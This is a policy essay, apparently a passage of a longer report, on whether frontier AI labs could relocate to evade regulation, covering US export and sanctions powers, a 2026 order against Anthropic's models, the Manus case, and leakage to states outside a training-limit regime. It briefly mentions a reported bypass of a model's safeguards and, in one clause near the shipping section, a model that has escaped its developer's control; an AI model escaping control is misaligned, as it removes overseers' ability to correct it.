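A lab could escape its home country's control only by moving all of its operations abroad, and even then the United States would have some power over it.

### Why American labs probably can't leave

Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, a February 2026 essay by Woodruff for an AI safety research group, makes the fullest case that relocation would fail. Woodruff imagines a lab that wants to escape American control, perhaps because of strict regulation or because officials are misusing their power. The argument has three premises:

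1. The lab would need to take its chips, money, weights and staff with it.
2. The president can already block most of these without asking Congress.
3. The government would use that power.

**Chips.** Under the Export Administration Regulations, a company that ships a controlled chip abroad is exporting it, even if the company keeps the chip. The president can tighten these rules by executive order. Woodruff thinks smuggling wouldn't work because smugglers usually move a few thousand chips at a time and a frontier lab would need millions. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled into China, but that took many buyers and several years, and officials didn't have one famous company to watch.

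OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so they couldn't take them abroad and would have to rent others there. Only about 18% of the world's AI compute is outside the United States and China, and American cloud companies control some of that. Buying new chips would also be hard, because the United States applies its export rules even to many foreign-made chips that depend on American software or equipment. It used this power in 2020 to cut Huawei off from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

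**Money.** The president can freeze a company's dealings with foreigners under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) if he declares an emergency over an unusual threat from abroad. Almost any move overseas would involve such dealings, for example leasing a building from a foreign landlord. Woodruff adds that nearly every large international bank wants to do business in the United States, so it would refuse a lab under American sanctions. Without those banks, the lab would have difficulty paying salaries.

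A court might ask what the foreign threat is when an American company decides to leave. Judges have usually deferred to presidents on this point, but they recently ruled against tariffs that President Trump based on the act. Woodruff replies that tariffs are taxes, whereas the act plainly allows a president to block transactions. This argument seems right for freezing money, which is how presidents have mostly used the act.

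**Weights.** A government would find it much harder to stop a file. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes. The file is then two terabytes, and an ordinary 10-gigabit connection could send it abroad in

2 × 10¹² × 8 ÷ 10¹⁰ = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as shipments that officials can track by serial number. Woodruff answers that a lab couldn't use stolen weights openly. If a highly capable model appeared abroad and nobody had seen the training run, officials would guess where it came from and could arrest the people responsible. The lab would still need chips to run the model and to train its successor.

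**Staff.** The argument is weakest here, because American officials can't easily stop thousands of engineers from taking jobs abroad. Woodruff accepts that individuals could leave with their private money, but doubts that they could compete with their old labs using only what they remembered. A lab might still manage if it were extremely far ahead of everyone else. Otherwise it would probably fall behind while it rebuilt and its old competitors kept training in the United States.

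The first two premises therefore hold up fairly well. The government has strong control over chips and money, weaker control over weights, and little control over people. Since a frontier lab needs all four, strong control over two of them is probably enough to stop it from relocating.

### A test of the government's power

Four months after Woodruff's essay, the Commerce Department used export controls against an American lab. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that night.

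*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence, effective immediately and without public consultation. According to Just Security, the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies exporting chip technology to China.

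The letter's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence in a short list of countries, such as Russia and China, but applied to foreigners from every country. A person who sends Fable a question never receives its weights or code, and the department had treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests many members thought the rules didn't already cover it.

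An order to keep the weights in the country would be easier to defend. Rozenshtein calls the weights the cleanest fit for export control law, because they are the technology itself. The Biden administration had put them on the control list, but the Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025, so in June 2026 the department had no standing control. It would have to send a letter before the lab copied the weights. The president might not be able to use IEEPA instead, since Congress has barred presidents from using it to restrict "informational materials". According to the Harvard Law Review, someone suing over the June order has already argued that Fable qualifies as such material.

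The legal doubts made little difference at first. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it within hours, and someone else filed the first lawsuit eleven days later. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security conditions, according to DW. A lab would need months to move its staff and computing abroad, so the government could stop it long before a judge decided whether the order was lawful. A court might still eventually let the lab leave.

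### Whether the government would use it

The June order also supports Woodruff's third premise. Officials who cut off worldwide access to two commercial models over a disputed security flaw would probably try to stop their developer from moving to another country. Woodruff compares such a move to Lockheed Martin, the arms manufacturer, announcing a move to Canada. Leaders of both American parties describe AI as vital to national security.

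One objection is that the same government has let American companies sell advanced chips abroad, including to China. Woodruff sees three differences. Chip sales bring profits, jobs and taxes to the United States, whereas a departing lab would take some of them away. Officials can argue that chip exports make other countries depend on American technology, but not that a lab's departure would. And a government can stop chip sales later, but would struggle to bring a lab back. The last two points are convincing. The first is weaker for a lab that moved its headquarters but kept most of its business in America, because it would take little away.

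Woodruff has a harder time ruling out a gradual move. A lab could put each new data centre abroad, hire more of its researchers there and never announce that it was leaving. If its computing power doubled every nine months and it built all the new capacity overseas, half would be abroad after nine months, three-quarters after 18 and seven-eighths after 27. Woodruff expects a backlash even to this, and notes that the lab would still have to stop relying on American banks and cloud companies. But the Biden-era rule that made companies keep at least half of their computing power in the United States is no longer in force, and American officials have supported large sites in the Gulf. They might not object to any single step, though they would have many chances to, since they can refuse permission for each large shipment of chips.

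A lab might also expect gentler treatment if it moved to an ally. Woodruff thinks the United States would block this too, perhaps by targeting the lab rather than the whole country, prosecuting its leaders and denying it particular services. The United States has put pressure on friendly countries before. It made foreign banks disclose Americans' accounts, pushed allies to restrict chip exports to China, and threatened European companies that traded with Iran.

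An ally has since shown interest in attracting a lab. In late June, while the controls on Fable were still in force, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, wrote to the European Commission to propose exploring "the strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union". He offered legal certainty, capital and market access. The Express Tribune's *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026) reports that he didn't explain how this could happen and admitted that people would doubt it. The Commerce Department lifted its controls two days after the letter became public.

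Pröll wanted to make sure Europeans could use the best models. Anthropic would still have had to comply with the EU's AI Act, which is stricter than anything in force in America. A European office wouldn't have protected it from the June order either, as long as its weights, computers and managers were in the United States. But the episode shows that harsh and unpredictable treatment at home can make other governments compete for a lab, even if their own rules are stricter.

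Controls on weights may also drive away staff. Rozenshtein warns that they would affect employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, and would make it very difficult for American labs to hire foreign researchers. If a government used this power often, its labs could lose some of their best staff even if they stayed in the country.

### A president who opposes restraint

The power to block a departure belongs mainly to the president, who may not want to restrain labs. If Congress capped training runs over President Trump's objections and a lab threatened to leave, he would probably still block the move, because he wants America to lead in AI. But he could also make leaving unnecessary by declining to enforce the cap, as the Treasury did with the law on company ownership. Or he could approve a large data centre in a country without a cap and let the lab train there while it remained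 American.

Congress could close part of this gap by applying the cap to American companies and their subsidiaries wherever they train. It could also forbid export licences for data centres that would help a lab avoid the cap. Officials who answer to the president would still have to enforce both rules, and courts would seldom force them to act.

The June order raises the opposite worry, that a president might restrain one lab for the wrong reasons. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said the government acted because someone had found a serious way around Fable's safeguards and Anthropic refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaw was minor and that other companies' models could do the same things. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on those models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was already in a dispute with Anthropic,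 celebrated the order. Rozenshtein concludes that Congress should set proper standards and a defined process. Clear standards would also give a lab less reason to leave.

### How companies respond to rules

Woodruff's argument concerns one country with unusually strong powers. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation* (2025), offer a more general model of what happens between a government and a technology company. It has three steps:

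1. The government decides whether to regulate an activity within its borders.
2. The company complies, withdraws from the market, or moves the activity to a country with weaker rules while still hoping to serve its old customers.
3. If the company moves the activity, the government either tolerates this or extends its rule to what the company does abroad.

A lab that trained a model in a lenient country and sold access elsewhere would be engaging in regulatory arbitrage, though Lancieri and colleagues call it evasion. Google did much the same with Google Books. It scanned the books in the United States, where courts accepted the scanning as fair use, and Europeans could still search the results.

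American officials took the third step against Microsoft. A court ruled in 2016 that the company didn't have to hand over emails stored in Ireland, so in 2018 Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which covers data that American companies hold anywhere. Lancieri and colleagues think arbitrage is fairly rare partly because companies expect governments to respond like this.

For a single country, the model has four possible results: the government does not regulate, companies comply, some companies comply while others avoid the rule, or companies leave the market. When several countries compete, a company can also share its gains with a lenient host by bringing jobs and tax revenue, which gives the host a reason to keep its rules weak while people elsewhere bear the harm. Lancieri and colleagues give Ireland's treatment of technology companies as an example.

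They describe four arrangements that could follow worldwide:

- Countries keep different rules and accept some arbitrage.
- They harmonise their rules.
- One large market's rule spreads to the others, as in the Brussels effect.
- Each country insists on its own regime, and companies have to build separate products or abandon some markets.

For AI, Lancieri and colleagues expect mostly the last of these, with occasional cooperation among allies, because governments consider the technology too important to let others set the rules. The dispute over Fable fits that forecast because one government's order led another to propose a European base for the company.

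The model doesn't put numbers on the company's choice, but a simple calculation shows why strict rules tempt companies more than mild ones. Let *A* be the cost a lab would avoid by moving, *M* the cost of the move, *q* the chance that its government blocks it, and *B* the further loss if that happens. The lab gains on average only if

(1 − *q*)*A* > *M* + *qB*.

Suppose moving costs $10 billion and a failed attempt costs another $20 billion. If the government has a 20% chance of blocking the move, the lab should try it when the rule would cost more than $17.5 billion. If the chance is 80%, the rule would have to cost more than $130 billion. No audit or safety report costs close to either amount, but a permanent ban on larger training runs might cost that much for a company whose computing bill was to be $50 billion in 2026 alone.

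*A* counts only the costs that moving would remove. Under a rule tied to sales, a lab that moves but keeps its customers still has to comply, so *A* is almost zero. The lab may also find cheaper ways than moving to reduce its obligations. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) classifies ways companies could minimise their duties under the EU's AI Act without clearly breaking it, and a lab would presumably try those before moving thousands of people.

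### Threats to leave Europe and California

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would stop operating in Europe if it couldn't. Two days later he said OpenAI had no plans to leave. The next month the European Parliament voted for rules on general-purpose models, and they became law in 2024. OpenAI opened an office in Dublin and later signed the EU's Code of Practice.

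Ordinary lobbying may have achieved more than the threat. *Time* magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had privately urged European officials not to treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default, and that the draft had moved toward the company's position. It's hard to know how much of that change OpenAI caused, since many other companies wanted the same thing.

Companies have more often withheld a product from a market than moved out of it. Meta kept a new model out of the EU in 2024. Apple delayed its AI features there the same year, citing the EU's competition rules for large platforms, and brought them to European iPhones the following spring. A company that withholds a product loses some sales but doesn't have to move anyone, so the threat to withhold is more believable than the threat to leave.

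Smaller companies move more easily. An opinion piece in Encompass, a European affairs magazine, cites one person's count of 136 start-ups that left Europe within 18 months because of the AI Act. The count is weak evidence, since founders may leave for investors or customers and blame the law, and much of the Act wasn't yet in force. The same piece quotes the head of Siemens, the German engineering company, as saying that much of a €1 billion investment in industrial AI would go to the United States because of European regulation, a shift Siemens could make without relocating.

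In August 2024 OpenAI warned that a California bill, SB 1047, could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Senator Scott Wiener, who had introduced the bill, replied that moving wouldn't help because the bill covered companies that did business in California, wherever they had their headquarters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. His main objection was that it regulated models according to their size and cost rather than how risky their use was, but he also noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. A year later he signed the milder SB 53, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still have their headquarters in the state.

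A lab's warning that it might leave can also become part of a bargain. In September 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state blocked the company's restructuring. OpenAI denied having plans to leave. In October California's Attorney General agreed not to oppose the restructuring, and listed a commitment to stay in the state among the concessions he had won. He also secured promises on safety, but OpenAI had still received something in exchange for staying.

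### Manus and China's controls

The clearest recent case of an AI company relocating is Butterfly Effect, the developer of Manus, an agent that browses the web and writes reports. In 2025 it raised $75 million in a round led by Benchmark, an American investment firm. It then closed its offices in Beijing and Wuhan, laid off staff there and re-incorporated in Singapore. According to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026), the new registration let it get around limits that the United States, rather than China, had placed on investment in Chinese AI firms.

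Meta bought Manus that December for more than $2 billion. Chinese officials soon opened an investigation, and in the spring of 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, ordered Meta to undo the purchase. From the start of June, Meta barred Manus's staff from its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). In August Manus announced that it would become independent again. It also told some users that it would delete the data they had generated since the sale, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

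China thus undid a sale between an American buyer and a company registered in Singapore. Meta probably complied partly to protect its revenue from China. Its apps are blocked there, but Chinese advertisers who want foreign customers pay it billions of dollars a year. A buyer with no Chinese revenue might have resisted.

The order didn't reverse the move, since Manus is still a Singapore company. Manus was also much easier to move than a frontier lab would be. It built its agent largely on other companies' models, so it had no large data centres to leave behind. Alibaba or DeepSeek would have far more to leave behind in China, and the government would be watching them more closely.

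Chinese officials can also restrict people's travel in ways that would be difficult in America. *The Information*, a technology news site, reported in March 2025 that some DeepSeek employees had been told to hand in their passports. In 2020 China added the kind of algorithm that chooses videos on TikTok to its list of restricted technology exports, giving the government a say in any sale of the app to an American buyer.

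### How much weight a threat deserves

Legislators considering a national law in the United States or China should give little weight to a lab's threat to relocate entirely. Either government could probably stop the move, and the lab would lose years of work by trying. Legislators should take a warning that the next data centre will go abroad more seriously, because companies already build overseas, often with government approval. They can reduce that risk by applying the law to their own countries' companies wherever those companies operate. They can do less about researchers who leave one at a time, or about investment that shifts to a country that hasn't joined a common regime.

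A state such as California is in a weaker position. It has no export controls, and the United States Constitution largely prevents it from stopping a company from moving to Texas. Legislators could reasonably worry about losing jobs and tax revenue. But if the state's law covers every company that does business there, a lab wouldn't escape it just by moving.

Britain has more reason to worry about losing Google DeepMind. Google could move the lab's researchers and projects to California without selling the company or finding a new host country. British ministers can block some transfers of sensitive technology, and in 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision technology to a Chinese company. Using that power to stop Google from reorganising its own research would be a much bigger step. The EU has many customers but few frontier labs, so it is more likely to lose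 access to new models than to lose a lab.

Whether a lab would leave also depends on the kind of limit. A lab that threatens to leave over an annual audit is probably bluffing, because moving would cost far more than the audit. A lab has much more to gain by leaving if a government plans to cap or halt training, so the government should have its controls on chips and weights in place before it announces such a limit.

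## Countries that stay outside a common regime

Suppose the United States, China and most of their allies agree to restrain their labs, and several dozen other states, called non-parties, decline to sign. The danger is leakage, in which restricted activity reappears in a country without the restriction. This could happen even if every existing lab stayed where it was, because someone could start a new one in a non-party state.

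Leakage to non-member countries weakens some restraints more than others. If members only require safety audits, they keep most of the benefit even when a few labs elsewhere go unaudited. A halt is much more fragile because, in MIRI's view, a single reckless project in a non-member country could defeat it.

### Why a state might stay out

Some governments would stay out to attract investment. Once members cap training, a country without a cap would be one of the few places where a lab could legally train a larger model, and investors may pay well for its land and electricity. MIRI expects companies there to lobby against joining, because they would keep the profits from a stronger model while everyone shared the danger. Small countries may also find monitoring expensive, since few have a substantial intelligence service to build on.

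Others would stay out because they don't trust the members. In June 2026, the American government made Anthropic cut off foreign users, less than two weeks after the company had extended access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, treats the episode as a reminder of how much other countries' access depends on Washington. After such a cutoff, a state may be unwilling to give up its own AI projects in return for a promise of access.

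A state with a dangerous neighbour may think limits are too risky. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons.

India also objected that the treaty favoured the countries that already had the bomb, and a cap on AI training would draw the same complaint. Under MIRI's draft, labs could keep using models they had already trained above the limit, but a country without such a model could never train one, so whoever led when the cap began would stay ahead. The lead that the United States and China hold over other countries was already a main subject of the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026).

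### Ships under flags of convenience

Shipowners have used havens for about a century. An owner can register a ship in a country where neither the owner nor the crew has any connection. People call this a flag of convenience when the owner chooses the country for its low taxes, cheap labour or light supervision. The flag state has the main duty to supervise the ship, but it also earns fees from the owner and can lose the business if it is strict.

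Port states have closed much of the gap left by countries that don't ratify shipping safety conventions. Since 1982, maritime authorities have coordinated inspections of foreign ships under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU), which now has 28 members, including Russia, whose membership is suspended. Inspectors can detain an unsafe ship until the owner repairs it, and ban repeat offenders. The main safety conventions require port states to give ships from non-parties "no more favourable treatment" than others, so a flag state can't exempt its ships by refusing to ratify.

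The Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 16,474 ship inspections, 688 detentions and 19 bans in 2025. It also puts each flag on a white, grey or black list based on its ships' record over three years.

| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Share of inspections | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 1,163 | 15 | 1.3% | White |
| United Kingdom | 696 | 19 | 2.7% | White |
| Malta | 3,637 | 101 | 2.8% | White |
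| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

Malta, the Marshall Islands, Liberia and Panama are among the largest open registries. Malta, Cyprus and Panama were all on the black list in the early 2000s, but Malta's record is now about as good as Britain's. Inspections probably helped, because a ship can count as low-risk and face fewer inspections only if its flag is on the white list. This gives shipowners a reason to choose a registry with a good record. But Malta and Cyprus also had to tighten their supervision to join the European Union in 2004.

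The effect of the inspections on safety at sea is harder to determine. The equivalent body for Asia and the Pacific credits them with a fall in accidents and cites a strong correlation with its detention rate, according to *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*. Better ships and navigation could explain some of the fall. TradeWinds reports a study in which more than 70% of the ships in serious incidents in 2020 or 2021 had not been inspected in port that year, though the pandemic had disrupted inspections.

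Some ships avoid the system altogether. The Paris MoU says that substandard ships may pass through its members' waters without calling at a port, so its inspectors never board them. Others sail under false flags, claiming a registration the flag state never gave them. Shipping Telegraph's *Ship detention rate for 2024 rises on European port state control body* reports that their number is growing.

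Member countries would have leverage over an outside AI lab that needs customers in their markets. They could bar their cloud companies from hosting its model or their banks from handling its payments until the model passed their tests. These restrictions would put less pressure on a government that wants a model for its own army, because it doesn't need those customers. They also wouldn't prevent someone from using an outsider's model to attack a member's networks, or stop a model that had escaped its developer's control.

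### What each gap would take

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP is a useful yardstick. At 40% of their top speed, 50,000 H100s would need 58 days.

To host a large AI data centre, a country outside the regime would need tens of thousands of chips that no member could switch off, about 50 megawatts of power, and a competent team. Few such countries would have 50,000 chips that no American company controlled, but a rich Gulf state might.

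MIRI points out that chips wear out and become obsolete, so a country cut off from new supplies would gradually fall behind. If a tenth of the 50,000 chips failed each year, about 29,500 would still work after five years, and the same run would take 98 days instead of 58. Better methods could shorten the run by far more than the failures lengthened it, although a country with few chips would be slow to discover them alone. An embargo therefore limits growth in a country's computing power much sooner than it removes the power the country already has, so MIRI thinks it vital that countries with very large numbers of advanced chips join.

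A lab in a country outside the regime could rent chips in a member state, but it would have to hide what it was doing from both the cloud company and the inspectors. At $2 per chip-hour, renting 100,000 H100s for 29 days would cost about $140 million, and an order that large would be conspicuous. Twenty shell companies could instead rent 5,000 chips each, at about $7 million per company, but the lab would then have to train one model across many sites with slow connections between them. MIRI's research limits are meant in part to prevent the development of better methods for such training.

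A lab in a member state could rent computing power from a data centre in a country outside the regime, where nobody would inspect the work. Moonshot expects delays if it loses its overseas computing. This is the best evidence that foreign chips matter, but it doesn't show how well anyone could hide a frontier training run.

**Researchers who emigrate.** Few people know how to build a frontier model. Scher and colleagues cite a 2025 interview in which David Luan, who led an AI lab at Amazon, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant computing budget. A few dozen of them might be enough to staff a new lab outside the regime, if it also had the chips.

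Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. The count includes people who left home long ago, so it is a poor guide to how many would go back. A halt could persuade more of them to return, because it would leave some of the world's best-paid engineers without the work they came to do.

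After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments worried that its weapons scientists would go to work for other countries, and in 1994 opened a centre in Moscow that paid the scientists for peaceful research. Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber later surveyed about 600 Russian scientists. Roughly a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran, but those with Western grants were less likely to say so. Far fewer seem to have moved. MIRI proposes similar paid placements for AI researchers, along with the threat of arrest for those who continue banned work abroad.

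**Openly released weights.** An outsider who starts with a published model can skip most of the computing. Suppose the model took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and the outsider improves it using another 10% of that compute. A thousand H100s could do the extra work in about five months, but would need four years to repeat the whole run.

Improving a published model would produce a frontier model only if the published one was already close to the frontier, and the best Chinese open-weight models have been some months behind. If members' labs kept advancing under a licensing system, an improved copy of an old model would soon fall further behind. Under a halt, members' models would stop improving, so the same copy might overtake them. Weights already in circulation are therefore a greater risk to a regime that stops training than to one that only slows it.

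A government could sign the agreement and secretly move its forbidden project to a friendly country that has not signed. It would have to get chips and engineers there unnoticed and trust the host with the result.

A country bound by an AI agreement could evade it by doing prohibited work in a country that hasn't joined. No such agreement exists yet, but Germany evaded arms limits this way after the First World War. The Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to have an air force or tanks, but the Soviet Union had not signed the treaty. From the mid-1920s until 1933, the German army used Soviet territory to train pilots at Lipetsk and later tank crews near Kazan. The cooperation continued even after a British newspaper exposed part of it in 1926. To prevent similar evasion with AI, Scher and colleagues would hold each member country responsible for its own part of a divided project, for example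 when a company in one country employs someone in a second to operate chips in a third.

### The American pause on virus research

People often cite gain-of-function research as a case of leakage, in which restricted work moves to countries without the restriction. This research gives a virus new abilities, sometimes making it more infectious or harmful, so that scientists can study how it might evolve. In October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. The pause initially affected 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, later exempted ten. A new review process replaced the pause in December 2017.

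The pause applied to American public money and didn't forbid the experiments, so a Chinese laboratory with Chinese funding could continue them.

The documented part of the story concerns EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit. Under an NIH grant that began in June 2014, it passed about $600,000 to the Wuhan Institute of Virology over five years. In 2016 NIH asked whether some planned experiments with hybrid bat coronaviruses fell under the pause. EcoHealth argued that they didn't, and NIH agreed on the condition that the researchers stop and report it if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as the original virus. In 2021 NIH told Congress that mice infected with one hybrid had become sicker than those infected with the original, and that EcoHealth hadn't reported this promptly. EcoHealth said it had reported the data in 2018.

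NIH says this work did not meet its policy's definition of gain-of-function research, while critics such as the biologist Richard Ebright say it did. People also dispute whether the Covid-19 pandemic began in a laboratory. NIH says the viruses studied under this grant were too distantly related to the pandemic virus to have become it, but that doesn't establish what else the institute was doing.

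The public record does not show that the pause moved any project abroad. The Wuhan grant began four months before the pause, and Chinese scientists were already doing similar work. In 2013 a team in Harbin reported hybrids of bird flu and human flu that spread through the air between guinea pigs.

American money continued to fund disputed experiments abroad because the funder largely accepted the grantee's reading of the rule. In 2023, a government audit found that NIH had not monitored the grant effectively. In AI, a lab could pay a foreign partner for research that the lab's own regulator had paused. MIRI's draft would bar member countries and their citizens from funding, supervising or teaching banned research anywhere, but someone independent of the lab would still have to decide which research the ban covered.

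### What members could offer and threaten

Members can try to make joining more attractive than staying out. MIRI suggests offering access to the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial uses, giving poorer countries technical help, and having richer members pay more of the monitoring costs. The June cut-off makes a promise of access hard to believe. A member could make it more credible by letting partner countries run approved models in inspected data centres on their own territory, so that the US government couldn't suddenly shut them off, but each extra copy of the weights would also have to be guarded.

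MIRI's draft combines these benefits with strict supply controls. Members would normally approve sales of AI chips to each other and refuse them to non-parties. The rules for chipmaking machines would be tighter, even between members, because a country might build a factory, leave the agreement, and keep producing chips for many years. The Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would have to approve each transfer. It could also limit total chip production to prevent members from stockpiling chips before withdrawing.

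Such controls can work for years and still be evaded. During the Cold War, Western countries jointly restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc. In the early 1980s, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and a Norwegian partner sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines, which helped it make quieter submarine propellers.

Scher and colleagues propose that if a state tries to build superintelligence anyway, members should begin with diplomacy, trade sanctions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, members could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Any such action would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker would have to publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping. The attacker could not annex territory or try to change the government. Other members would promise not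 to retaliate.

A single member could decide on such an attack, because the Executive Council would review it only afterwards. A state that wanted to leave the agreement would first have to spend 12 months helping to disable its large chip clusters, and after leaving it would be subject to the same measures.

MIRI offers North Korea and Iran, which had both been parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as examples of how the world can respond. Neither example is very reassuring. Sanctions hurt North Korea badly, yet it tested a bomb in 2006 and has kept its weapons. Sabotage and air strikes delayed Iran's nuclear programme, but further attacks were still needed. A delay might be more useful with AI if the members used the time to solve the safety problems that led them to halt. But a government under attack might also hide its chips better, or conclude that it needed a powerful model to defend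 itself.

### Outsiders who never agreed

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties states that a treaty cannot bind a state that has not consented to it. A country outside an AI agreement would therefore not be breaking a commitment by training a large model. The members would be holding it to a limit that two governments had largely written and could change without consulting it.

Members of a common regime can take some measures against a country outside it without that country's consent. The Netherlands, for example, may generally decide who can buy Dutch chipmaking machines, just as a port state may decide which ships can enter. Members have a weaker legal case if they also press third countries to stop trading with the outsider. An attack is much harder to justify, because the UN Charter forbids force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's permission.

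Scher and colleagues rely on self-defence, arguing that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone and could arrive too quickly for states to wait until it had done harm. The UN Charter, however, allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi reactor, which Israel said was meant to prevent a future nuclear attack. Many lawyers accept self-defence against an imminent attack, but a training run whose danger experts dispute falls far short of one.

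The moral reply is stronger than the legal one. People in other countries didn't consent to the outsider's gamble either, and if the project really might kill them, the outsider can't claim that it is purely a domestic matter. The same argument gives Kenya or Brazil a complaint against the United States and China, whose labs impose most of the risk today. Those two governments would have a better claim to police outsiders if they had first restrained their own labs and given other countries a real say in the limits.

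### What middle powers could do together

Chatham House's *What the Burnham government should do in its foreign policy* (2026) defines a middle power as any internationally influential country other than the United States or China. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) says these countries increasingly see a need to cooperate and that Britain should help. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (April 2026) names France, Germany and Canada as possible partners.

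Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes a choice for countries between aligning with a superpower and coordinating with one another. Alignment may bring access to better models but doesn't guarantee it in a crisis. Countries that coordinate could share warnings through the existing network of AI safety institutes and bargain as a bloc with the labs, which want their trust as customers. Britain, Switzerland or Singapore could host emergency talks if the American and Chinese governments stopped talking to each other.

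So far, middle powers have often aligned with a larger power. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* gives the example of Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing AI supply chains. Japan and South Korea joined early, and the European Union followed in June 2026 after France initially objected. In Brookings' view, countries fall back on such groups because they haven't built one of their own.

Middle powers control important parts of the chip supply chain. Winter-Levy and colleagues, who focus on keeping access to frontier models, find that this kind of leverage is useful in almost every future they consider, and most useful where AI threatens middle powers most. A group of middle powers could use the same leverage to demand limits on the labs, but it would struggle to pursue both goals, because a country that wants the next model as soon as possible has little reason to delay it.

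The Oxford Martin School's blueprint proposes that "bridge powers" build frontier models together, although it says keeping up would probably require much more investment. Such a project would reduce their dependence on the United States and China. It would also create another frontier lab, and if the host countries stayed outside a common regime, they would become the largest source of leakage.

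Middle powers could more easily agree not to be havens. Each could refuse to host a training run that the lab's home state had forbidden, and require its cloud companies to identify large customers. They wouldn't need permission from Washington or Beijing, since the data centres are on their own territory. They would lose some of the investment that tempts countries to stay out, and each country that joined would make the remaining havens more valuable.
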